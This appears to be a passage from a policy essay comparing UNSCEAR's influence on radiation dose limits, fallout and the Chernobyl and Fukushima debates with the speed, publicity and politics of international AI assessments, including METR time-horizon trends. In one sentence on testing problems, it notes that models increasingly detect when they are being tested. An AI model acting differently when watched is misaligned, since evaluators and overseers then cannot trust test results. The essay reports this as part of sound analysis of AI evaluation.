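For its permanent posts, though, the committee depends on the UN's cash. In mid-2026 the Assembly changed, for a trial period, the rules on credits the UN owes its member states. The UN will now separate credits it should return automatically from those tied up because a country has not fully paid its dues. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, expected the change to save about $1.2 billion in cash over twelve months, according to PassBlue's *We've Prevented a Crash, Says UN Controller About the Organization's Cash Woes* (2026). If that is enough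 to end the hiring freeze, UNSCEAR may get its data analyst, at least two years after the search began.

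## How much influence does UNSCEAR have?

UNSCEAR strongly influences radiation law but only weakly influences public opinion. Its estimates of cancer risk reach national rules through a few specialist bodies. But many residents and campaigners have rejected its conclusions about Chernobyl and Fukushima, or have never heard of them.

### From a risk estimate to a dose limit

The limit on workers' radiation exposure shows how the specialist route works. In the years after 1990, most countries lowered it from 50 millisieverts a year to 20 because scientists had concluded that radiation causes several times more cancer than they had thought.

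Most of the evidence came from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 1975 researchers attributed about 205 cancer deaths in the group they were following to radiation, and by 1985 about 340. They had also recalculated the doses from the two bombs. The longer record changed how they projected risk over a lifetime, as Upton, in *Risk Estimates for Carcinogenic Effects of Radiation*, explains. The older, additive model assumed that a given dose adds the same number of deaths a year at every later age. The multiplicative model assumes that it raises the usual death rate by a fixed percentage:

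- additive: extra deaths at age *a* = A
- multiplicative: extra deaths at age *a* = M × q(*a*)

Here q(*a*) is the usual cancer death rate at that age, and A and M depend on the dose and the age at exposure. Cancer becomes much more common in old age, so the second model predicts many more deaths as people who are still young grow old. The data on the survivors fitted this model better. For cancers other than leukaemia, the extra deaths per gray rose from about 2 a year per 10,000 people in their thirties to about 31 among those over 70.

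In 1977 UNSCEAR estimated that if 10,000 people each received 1 gray, 250 would die of cancer as a result. In 1988 it put the number at 700 to 1,100 using a multiplicative model and 400 to 500 using an additive one.

The main reader of these figures was the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a non-governmental scientific organisation founded in 1928 that recommends dose limits. At a meeting in Como in 1987, ICRP set up a group under Upton to evaluate the new estimates from UNSCEAR and from a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. UNSCEAR's higher estimate was about 11 per cent per sievert for a large dose received all at once. Halving it to allow for small doses gives roughly 5 per cent, as UNSCEAR (1994) later set out. In 1990 ICRP replaced its previous figure of 1 per cent with 5 per cent for the whole population and 4 per cent for workers.

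Setting a dose limit requires a judgement about how much risk is too much, as well as an estimate of the risk. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011) describes how ICRP made that judgement, as told by two insiders, the former ICRP chair Roger Clarke and the former British regulator Wendy Bines. ICRP judged that a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that workers would ordinarily accept, which adds up to 4.7 per cent over a 47-year career. A worker who received 50 millisieverts every year of that career would accumulate 2.35 sieverts. At the old risk figure, this meant a 2.4 per cent chance of a fatal cancer, half the tolerable level, but at the new figure it meant 9.4 per cent, twice that level. At 20 millisieverts a year, the chance is just under 4 per cent, or about 5 per cent with an allowance for non-fatal cancers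 and hereditary harm.

The members of ICRP still split six to six on a flat limit of 20 millisieverts a year, in what Clarke believes was the only vote the main commission ever held. The chair, Dan Beninson, favoured the flat limit but would not use his casting vote. The commission compromised on an average of 20 a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
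| ICRP's estimate of fatal cancer risk | 1% per sievert (1977) | 5% per sievert, or 4% for workers (1990) |
| ICRP's limit for workers | 50 millisieverts a year | 20 a year, averaged over five years |
| ICRP's limit for the public | 5 millisieverts a year | 1 a year |
| European directive | 1980 | 1996 |
| Main British regulations | 1985 | 1999 |

The limit passed from ICRP into national law by two routes. The first was the international Basic Safety Standards, which many governments copy into their own rules. The IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency) says that the 1990 recommendations "form the basis" of these standards. UNSCEAR notes that eight organisations sponsor the current version, including WHO and the International Labour Organization. The second route was the European Union's own standards, which its members must put into law. The European Commission proposed a new directive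 in 1993, governments adopted it in 1996, and Britain's regulations followed in 1999. British employers had to keep to 20 millisieverts a year unless they could show that this was impracticable for a particular worker, an exception they have rarely if ever used.

The British limit came eleven years after UNSCEAR's estimate, and ICRP took only two of those years. UNSCEAR's slowness therefore reduces its influence less than one might expect, because the governments that use its findings are even slower.

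### How much of this was UNSCEAR's doing?

The new limit changed the law more than working conditions, because most British workers were already receiving far less than 20 millisieverts when it took effect. Since 1985, employers had been required to investigate whenever a worker's dose reached 15 millisieverts in a year, and many treated that figure as the real limit.

The United States did not adopt ICRP's 1990 recommendations because, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, it had just finished a long revision of its own rules and did not want to start again. In 2009 it was still considering whether to adopt ICRP's next set. But it was an exception. ICRP later wrote that "nearly all countries" had put its 1990 limits into their legislation.

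ICRP would probably have raised its risk figure even if UNSCEAR had not existed. The American committee analysed the same survivors and estimated 885 deaths per 10,000 people, in the middle of UNSCEAR's range. UNSCEAR added the agreement of scientists from 21 countries, including the Soviet Union and China. Soviet and Chinese regulators would have been less comfortable basing their rules on an American estimate alone.

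Since then, UNSCEAR has exerted much of its influence by confirming the number. In 1994 it reviewed more studies and concluded that 5 per cent per sievert still seemed valid. ICRP's 2007 recommendations assume about the same figure, according to the Health Protection Agency (HPA), which then advised the British government on radiation. The estimates in UNSCEAR's 2025 cancer annex work out at 3 to 8 per cent per gray. These reports gave regulators a reason to leave the rules alone, though this kind of influence seldom makes news.

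None of this required publicity, because ICRP's experts read the evidence themselves. Some people called for lower limits during the 1980s, but ICRP resisted. It acknowledged at Como that the risk of fatal cancer might have doubled, though it argued that good practice kept doses far below the limits anyway. It lowered the limits only after its experts had reviewed the new evidence. UNSCEAR's 1993 report ran to 928 pages, according to the IAEA, and an ICRP representative sat in while the committee was preparing it. ICRP also has an observer in the expert group now reviewing radiation's effects on the nervous system, and UNSCEAR's secretariat attends as an observer when the IAEA's committees discuss safety standards.

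At the committee's fiftieth anniversary, Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, called UNSCEAR "one of the least understood acronyms in the world" but also a key instrument in developing international protection standards, according to UN News' *UN committee that seeks to make world safe from radiation celebrates 50th*.

### Fallout and the test ban

UNSCEAR's most famous achievement came when radiation was front-page news. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Over the next few years, parents in many countries learned that their children's milk contained strontium-90 from the explosions. UNSCEAR published its first two reports during this alarm, in 1958 and 1962. In the first, it concluded that ending the contamination from nuclear explosions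 would benefit human health. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

The IAEA's *UNSCEAR* credits the two reports with providing the scientific basis for the treaty. Werner Burkart, then a deputy head of the agency, made a similar claim at the anniversary, according to the IAEA. Partners of the committee made both statements at a time of celebration, and neither includes evidence that negotiators relied on the reports.

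Historians give a more complicated account. Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* that fallout became unacceptable through a worldwide "politics of risk", in which people fought over how uncertain the science was, how much harm was tolerable and what governments should do. On this view, UNSCEAR was one of many participants. Higuchi also points out that the treaty began as an arms control measure and only later gained an environmental purpose. Some historians even suggest that the committee helped delay a ban, because governments could answer calls for one by saying that experts were still studying the matter.

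The dates fit the historians' account better. The three powers stopped testing in late 1958, a few months after the first report, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the heaviest testing of all followed. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 then gave both sides a new reason to negotiate. France, a founding member of UNSCEAR, did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

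The reports probably still helped. They gave governments on both sides a common set of figures, so neither side could easily dismiss the danger as the other's propaganda. But there was no equivalent of ICRP to turn those figures into a ban. Leaders had to want one, and public alarm gave them a reason. Publicity may matter most when nobody has the routine job of acting on a finding, though in this case the publicity was about fallout rather than the committee.

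### What the public made of Chernobyl and Fukushima

People living near Chernobyl had formed their views of the accident's effects long before UNSCEAR gave its full assessment. In 1990 and 1991 an international team organised by the IAEA examined residents of contaminated villages and compared them with residents of uncontaminated villages nearby. Most adults in both groups believed or suspected that radiation had made them ill.

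UNSCEAR was slow to address their main fear, thyroid cancer in children. In June 1994, two years after the first alarm in Belarus, it wrote that it was aware of reports of such cancers and intended to examine them in future. Caution was reasonable because screening had improved, but parents had to wait until 2000 for the committee's judgement, which confirmed what local doctors had long been saying.

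The committee also refused to predict how many people Chernobyl would eventually kill, because it considered the effects of low doses too uncertain. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN bodies and governments in which UNSCEAR took part, estimated up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people. Greenpeace responded a year later with an estimate of about 93,000 deaths worldwide, and a 2009 book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues claimed 985,000. The book attributed almost any unexplained rise in deaths to radiation, and reviewers criticised it severely. Declining to give a number was more honest of UNSCEAR than giving a false one, but it left newspapers to choose among other groups' estimates.

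The committee's updated Chernobyl annex appeared in February 2011, and the Fukushima accident two weeks later made it newsworthy. That April, the *Guardian* columnist George Monbiot used it to accuse the anti-nuclear movement of misleading people about radiation. Helen Caldicott, an Australian doctor and campaigner whom he had singled out, replied in the same newspaper that it was nuclear power's apologists who were misleading people. The publicity brought the annex new readers but did not change the minds of those who already distrusted UN bodies on nuclear matters.

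Doctors in several national branches of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War wrote a detailed critique of UNSCEAR's conclusion that Fukushima would cause no detectable rise in cancer among the public. They objected that the committee had relied on Japan's own atomic energy agency for estimates of the radioactive release, and on official food measurements. They also thought most people would take "no discernible increase" to mean "no harm".

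The critics were right on that last point. UNSCEAR estimated that the accident would eventually give Japan's population a combined dose of about 48,000 person-sieverts, which is the average dose multiplied by the number of people. Applying ICRP's 5 per cent per sievert gives about 2,400 deaths over several decades, in a country where cancer kills around 370,000 people a year. No study could detect an increase that small. UNSCEAR advises against this kind of multiplication because nobody has measured the risk at such tiny doses, and it may be smaller than assumed or zero. Its reasons are good, but a reader who knows that regulators assume every dose carries some risk can fairly ask why the assumption stops applying after an accident.

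The committee's defenders have the better case on thyroid cancer. Fukushima prefecture offered ultrasound scans to everyone who was 18 or under at the time of the accident, and doctors found far more cancers than national statistics would predict. The epidemiologist Toshihide Tsuda and colleagues argued in 2015 that the rate was about 30 times the normal one and that radiation was probably the cause. But they compared scanned children with a population in which doctors mostly find the disease once it causes symptoms. UNSCEAR judged the study too open to bias to support its conclusion and attributed the cases to the sensitivity of the scans. The estimated doses were also far lower than those around Chernobyl. The critics' best reply is that these estimates are shaky because officials measured the thyroids of only about 1,100 children in the weeks after the accident.

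Surveys suggest public beliefs moved only slowly towards the committee's view. Early in 2012, about 60 per cent of evacuees who answered the prefecture's health survey thought radiation was likely to harm future generations' health. The share fell below 40 per cent within a few years, but the fall began before UNSCEAR's full report came out. Around the tenth anniversary, Japan's environment ministry found that roughly 40 per cent of people nationwide still expected such effects, although studies of the bomb survivors' children have found none. Neither survey tested whether people had heard of UNSCEAR, so they cannot show whether its reports persuaded their readers.

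Even well-informed people have ignored or rejected the findings. In January 2022 five former prime ministers of Japan wrote to the European Commission to oppose nuclear power, and said that many children in Fukushima were suffering from thyroid cancer. The environment minister protested and pointed to UNSCEAR's conclusions. But when the government cites UNSCEAR, people who already distrust the government have a reason to distrust UNSCEAR too. More publicity would not solve that problem and could make it worse.

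National agencies do some of the persuading. In 2010 the HPA published a commentary defending risk estimates that draw on UNSCEAR's reviews against critics who thought the estimates far too low. UNSCEAR's secretariat, a few people in Vienna, cannot answer local questions in the local language. A national agency can, but it will persuade people only as far as they trust it, and after 2011 many people in Fukushima had little trust in any official body.

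### The ozone panels

The expert panels that serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, have had more effect than UNSCEAR but are not much better known. One panel covers the science of the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. The treaty requires its members to review their controls at least every four years in light of the panels' reports, which governments do not approve line by line. A new report typically gets a day or two of news coverage.

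The members can act on a report quickly. If a chemical is already on the treaty's list, they can tighten the controls on it at their regular meeting, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. In 1987 they agreed only to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main cause of ozone loss. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. They also ended rich countries' production of halons, used in fire extinguishers, from 1994, after the technology panel found that users could manage with recycled stocks. Countries have now phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals that the treaty was meant to eliminate. In their 2022 assessment, the panels expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic.

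The panels deserve only part of the credit. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they had substitutes to sell. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 also alarmed the public, much as fallout had, and that alarm helped create the treaty. After that, the panels could work quietly, and the treaty's members kept tightening the rules even though most people had stopped thinking about ozone by the mid-1990s.

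In a 2003 history of the treaty, the political scientist Edward Parson gives particular weight to the technology panel. Its members included engineers from the industries that used the chemicals, who could tell governments which uses had a substitute and when. UNSCEAR offers nothing comparable because its mandate leaves out costs.

Having a ready user with the power to act in practice seems to matter more than fame. The IPCC is far more famous than the ozone panels, and it too has a user, in the climate treaty. But the treaty's members usually need consensus to act, and cutting emissions costs them much more than replacing the gas in a refrigerator. ICRP has no legal power, but governments habitually adopt its recommendations, which has nearly the same effect.

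One of UNSCEAR's own reviews had no such user. In 1994 the committee announced its first review of how radiation affects plants and animals, and it completed the review in 1996. ICRP was then concerned almost entirely with people, and it did not add protection of the environment to its general recommendations until 2007. By contrast, ICRP had acted on UNSCEAR's 1988 cancer estimates within two years. The cancer findings were more urgent, which explains part of the difference, but the two reviews were about equally obscure.

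## How quickly does an assessment of AI go out of date?

UNSCEAR can take years over a report partly because its findings last. It kept the same main estimate of cancer risk from 2006 to 2025. Statements about what AI can do are often out of date within months, so a slow assessment of AI would be badly wrong about capabilities for most of the time it was in use. It could still be right about why AI systems fail, how to test them and how they affect people's work.

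### The average age of the evidence

A report's evidence starts to age at the cut-off, the date after which the writers include no new research. Readers then rely on the report until the next one replaces it. Suppose the writers need L months to get from the cut-off to publication, and a new report comes out every C months. The evidence is L months old on publication day and L + C months old just before the next report, so its average age is:

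- A = L + C/2

If a body reports every six years and takes 18 months to publish, the evidence in its latest report is on average 18 + 36 = 54 months old. For an annual report with a three-month delay, the average is 3 + 6 = 9 months. The 54-month figure is too low for UNSCEAR, whose recent cycles have been much longer than six years.

Shortening only the delay or only the cycle would leave the evidence fairly old. If the slow body published within three months but still reported every six years, its evidence would be 39 months old on average. If it reported every year but still took 18 months to publish, the average age would be 24 months.

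How much AI changes in that time depends on what one measures. In July 2026 the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Anything that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(A/d) over A months. The table applies both doubling times to the two examples.

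| | Annual report, three-month delay | Six-yearly report, 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Publication day | 3 months: 1.3 to 1.7 times | 18 months: 6 to 23 times |
| Average age | 9 months: 2.4 to 4.8 times | 54 months: 210 to 11,600 times |
| Day before the next report | 15 months: 4.4 to 13 times | 90 months: 7,400 to 5.9 million times |

The slow report is further behind on the day it comes out than the annual one ever gets.

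The largest numbers are not forecasts. If AI could do two-hour tasks at the cut-off, growth of 210 times would mean tasks of about ten working weeks, and 11,600 times would mean more than eleven working years. The gap between those two results matters more than the results themselves. A reader who knows the trend can correct a nine-month-old report to within a factor of about two. With a 54-month-old report, the two doubling times give answers that differ by a factor of 55, so the reader can't work out what AI can do now.

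### How reliable is the doubling time?

The doubling times come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision, then try each task six times. METR fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, although the model usually finishes much sooner.

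The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It has grown faster since 2024, but the exact rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR changed its set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Because 89 days is just under three months, the range the UN AI panel gave in July was already a little slow. At the newer rate, the time horizon grows more than eightfold in nine months.

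The most recent update is from November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

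The trend may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. The estimate uses a broader index of capabilities, so it doesn't translate directly into task lengths. If task lengths did accelerate as much, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and a nine-month-old report would be behind by a factor of 23 instead of about five.

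Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even a quick assessment could not have used that evidence if it relied on published research.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling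 assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that modelling choices affect the results more as AI models come close to completing all the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

Even a 10 per cent error in the doubling time matters when the evidence is old. If the doubling time is between 3.6 and 4.4 months, rather than exactly 4, growth over nine months is by a factor of 4.1 to 5.7. Over 54 months, the factor is between about 4,900 and 33,000.

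Task length does not measure risk or usefulness at work. Danger also depends on safeguards and on who is using the system, and some harmful tasks are short, so doubling task length does not double the danger. METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizon in OpenAI's work also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. An assessment of what AI does in offices would therefore probably stay current for longer than an assessment of its test scores.

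### Statements that have already gone out of date

The *International AI Safety Report* is a yearly review by about 100 experts, backed by some 30 governments. It comes out within about two months of its cut-off date, so its evidence is only eight or nine months old on average.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* needed an update less than two months after its experts stopped writing. They finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, before the report came out in January. The chair, Bengio (2025), added a note at the front saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

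The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025. It reported that the best systems could complete software tasks of just over two hours with 50 per cent success, and tasks of 25 minutes with 80 per cent success. The two-hour figure matches METR's estimate for GPT-5, which METR had added to its results the previous August. The figure was therefore six months old on publication, although the evidence cut-off was only two months earlier. On 20 February METR added a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its horizon came to about 12 hours after METR corrected a modelling mistake in March. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

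Forecasters had the same trouble. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one forecaster's prediction of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a low guess of 15 hours and a high guess of 40. The prediction soon looked too low, because a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours.

The longer-range projections are also sensitive to the doubling time. Bengio and colleagues expected that, at the current pace, AI would complete well-specified software tasks of several days by 2030. If the length of task AI can complete starts at 25 minutes and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 48 hours of work after four years, roughly as they projected. Doubling every four months would get it there in two years and a few months.

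The same report lists five things that most experts agreed AI could not do. One was solving mathematical and scientific problems that need novel insight, which is now wrong because AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026. Another was independently carrying out projects that take several days. Tests show that this is largely out of date for well-specified software tasks, but Naam's comparison suggests that it still holds for much ordinary work. The other three have lasted better: producing text that is almost never false, doing useful physical work such as housework, and working as well in less common languages as in English. In July the UN AI panel still listed factual accuracy, languages and the physical world among AI's limitations.

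Bengio had already concluded that yearly reports were not enough. In October 2025 he began issuing shorter updates between editions because, as he explains in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. The UN AI panel can use its thematic briefs in the same way before its next annual report. That report will come out in time for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

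### Findings that last longer

The lifetimes in this table are rough guesses based on how the findings of 2025 and 2026 have held up so far.

| Kind of finding | Example | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | AI completes half of two-hour software tasks | Weeks or months |
| Incidents | Criminals are using AI in cyberattacks | Months for numbers, longer for causes |
| Particular tests | METR's January 2026 task set | About a year |
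| Problems with testing | Models can tell when someone is testing them | Years |
| Causes of failure | Fluent text is easier to produce than true text | Years, unless developers change how models work |
| Labour and social effects | Fewer jobs for young workers in some occupations | Years, but for older AI systems |
| Definitions | General-purpose AI can do a wide variety of tasks | Years |

Definitions and basic explanations have changed least. Both editions of the Safety Report define general-purpose AI in almost the same way, and the second reuses the first's neural network diagram with small changes. But some terms do change meaning over time. The UN AI panel calls AI "a moving target" because the word has covered several quite different technologies over the decades.

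Explanations of why AI fails also last fairly well. Language models learn to predict patterns in text, which makes it easier for them to write fluently than to write truthfully. How often a model makes things up can change with each release, but this explanation has held through many releases. Explanations of why AI improves seem to go out of date faster. Bengio and colleagues noted that within about a year the main source of progress had shifted from building larger models to refining them after their initial training.

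A test may be useful for only a year before models get nearly everything right. The general problems with testing last longer. Developers sometimes train models on the test questions by accident, models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and good scores often don't carry over to real work. Bengio and colleagues described all three problems in February, the UN AI panel raised the first two in July, and in November METR was still finding AI harder to measure. A slow, careful review of how to test AI could therefore stay useful through several generations of models.

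AI incidents are a poor subject for a slow report, because new ones keep happening. The UN AI panel points to databases kept by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which can add cases at any time. A slower review could use such a database to look for recurring causes.

Findings from a single study can go out of date at different rates. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed the tools were making them faster. The 19 per cent figure applies to the tools of that time and is probably out of date. The finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them will be useful for longer, because it gives researchers a reason not to rely on surveys that ask workers how much time they save.

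Evidence on jobs takes years to gather, so a slow body would lose less by waiting for it. The UN AI panel reports that employment has fallen by about 15 per cent, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. The workers' ages or the timing of the studies might also explain the difference. A group with several years to compare countries could test these explanations.

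However, this evidence describes AI from before the cut-off. If the data in a labour study are a year old when an assessment stops accepting research, the average age of the evidence in an annual report rises from 9 months to 21, and over those 21 months the software tasks that AI can do will have become 8 to 38 times as long. UNSCEAR's findings on radiotherapy have the same weakness. Old labour data can show how employers adjust to a new tool, but they are less useful for estimating how many jobs the newest tools will affect.

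### The growing pile of papers

Stanford University's AI Index counted about 102,000 publications on AI in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023. The 2023 count is three years old, and growth has probably sped up now that researchers use AI to write papers. If 100 experts divided the 2023 publications equally, each would get about 2,400. Most would be irrelevant to an assessment, but even if only one in thirty mattered, each expert would have 80 to read from that year alone. The IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming covered about 66 studies per author in total.

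A body that reports every six years would face more than six times as many papers at once as one that reports every year, but it could skip many of them. A paper that only measures a particular model's performance is of little use once nobody runs that model. A body that reports every year can't wait to see which papers will matter, so it has to judge more of them while they are new.

The UN AI panel reports that AI-assisted screening may have cut the work of reviewing literature by roughly 60 per cent in some research settings. With a reduction that large, reviewers could get through two and a half times as many papers with the same effort. But screening only picks out the papers worth reading, and experts still have to decide whether each study is sound.

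### What a slow assessment could still do

A body that reported on AI every few years would be most useful on definitions, testing methods, the causes of failures and the effects on work and society. It could also check which earlier forecasts and test results had predicted what AI later did in practice, which cannot be done quickly. But it could not tell a government whether the newest model is safe to release.

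If a slow report does mention capabilities, it should give each number a date and a rate of change. A reader in February 2026 who started from METR's August 2025 time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and assumed it doubled every four to seven months, would have expected a horizon of four to six and a half hours. That is well short of METR's corrected figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but closer to it than the two hours in the new Safety Report.

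## How have international AI assessments balanced speed, publicity and political support?

The UN AI panel and the *International AI Safety Report* are international assessments that try to keep pace with AI. Both publish quickly and seek attention, and most governments support them. In February 2026, however, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members and declined to back the Safety Report's second edition. Speed and publicity don't explain either decision well. Haste has caused other problems, most clearly in the panel's procedures and its definition of AI.

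| Date | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | – | Governments commission it at a summit in Britain |
| May 2024 | – | Interim version |
| January 2025 | – | First edition |
| August 2025 | General Assembly creates the panel by consensus | – |
| October and November 2025 | – | Two short updates |
| February 2026 | Assembly appoints 40 members, 117–2 | Second edition |
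| March 2026 | First meeting | – |
| July 2026 | Preliminary report | – |
| September 2026 | First thematic brief | – |

### The Safety Report

The Safety Report grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio has chaired it throughout, and the British government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Governments, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. A government can therefore refuse to endorse the report but, unlike at the IPCC, it can't strike out a sentence or delay publication.

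Outside reviewers also comment, including civil society groups and staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those companies know more about their models than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavourable assessment.

The timetable follows the AI summits. The interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and the two full editions came out about two weeks before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Bengio discussed the second edition with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the head of the British institute on 20 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The first short update between editions covered capabilities, and the second covered safeguards.

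Thirty countries nominated advisers for the first edition, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya. Britain, China and the European Union were among the backers of the second, but the United States was not. The change of American government explains this refusal better than anything about the report, because the chair, the format and the publicity barely changed between editions. The Biden administration supported the first edition while the experts were writing it, and President Trump took office nine days before it came out.

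### Consensus in August, a vote in February

Creating the UN panel took much longer than producing its first report. The idea came from an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023, and governments adopted it the next year in the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain then led "arduous" negotiations over the details, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*.

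Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in those negotiations, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Almost everyone wanted to keep big technology companies from influencing it. Governments also wanted to limit the UN itself to logistics, because its agencies compete for money and mandates in this field.

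Member states could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke writes that member states had been unwilling to entrust it to that office.

The resolution passed without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that the United States chose not to demand a vote. At the same meeting, the United States demanded one on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it.

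The American position had hardened by February. When the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's 40 nominees, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

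At that point the panel had not met, elected its co-chairs or written anything, so the United States cannot have been reacting to its findings. The delegate spoke of sovereignty and technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition" in this century. This fits UNSCEAR's history, in which governments objected when they had something at stake.

Publicity may still have played a small part. Guterres had announced the panel at a press conference, so the US government was unlikely to overlook it. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed two people, one of them American, to the UN's little-known Joint Inspection Unit, and nobody asked for a vote.

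Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but abstained because he objected to the Russian nominee, who he said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain's delegate voted in favour and advised the new members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

### A report in four months

The panel first met on 3 March and had to report by the start of July. Its members split into seven working groups, met for three days in Madrid in April and held more than 60 online meetings. According to the United Nations, Ressa said at the launch that the writing took about a month and a half and that the figures ran through May. Much of the report's data was therefore only a month or two old, though the studies behind it were often older.

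The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could move this fast partly because others had done some of the work. Its central theme is that governments must either act now on too little evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late, and it cites the Safety Report for that argument. Bengio leads both projects, so governments should not treat their agreement as two independent opinions.

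In Madrid the members also decided that no single member could veto the report. Each would read the finished text and either approve it or have a disagreement recorded at the end. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that no one had recorded a disagreement, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The published text claims a "broad consensus" and says that members need not endorse every point.

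The panel's 40 members include nationals of China, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Ressa told the Assembly that national differences had not been the hardest part, and that the debate had been about risks and opportunities. She was praising her own panel, but all its members put their names to the report while the world's press waited for it. Scientists from rival countries can evidently agree despite publicity. The panel's members had an easier task than IPCC delegates, though, because they spoke only for themselves.

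The need for agreement made the report more cautious. Ressa described it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Critics of the IPCC have long complained that consensus has the same effect there, and removing governments from the process has not solved the problem.

### The launch and the demand for recommendations

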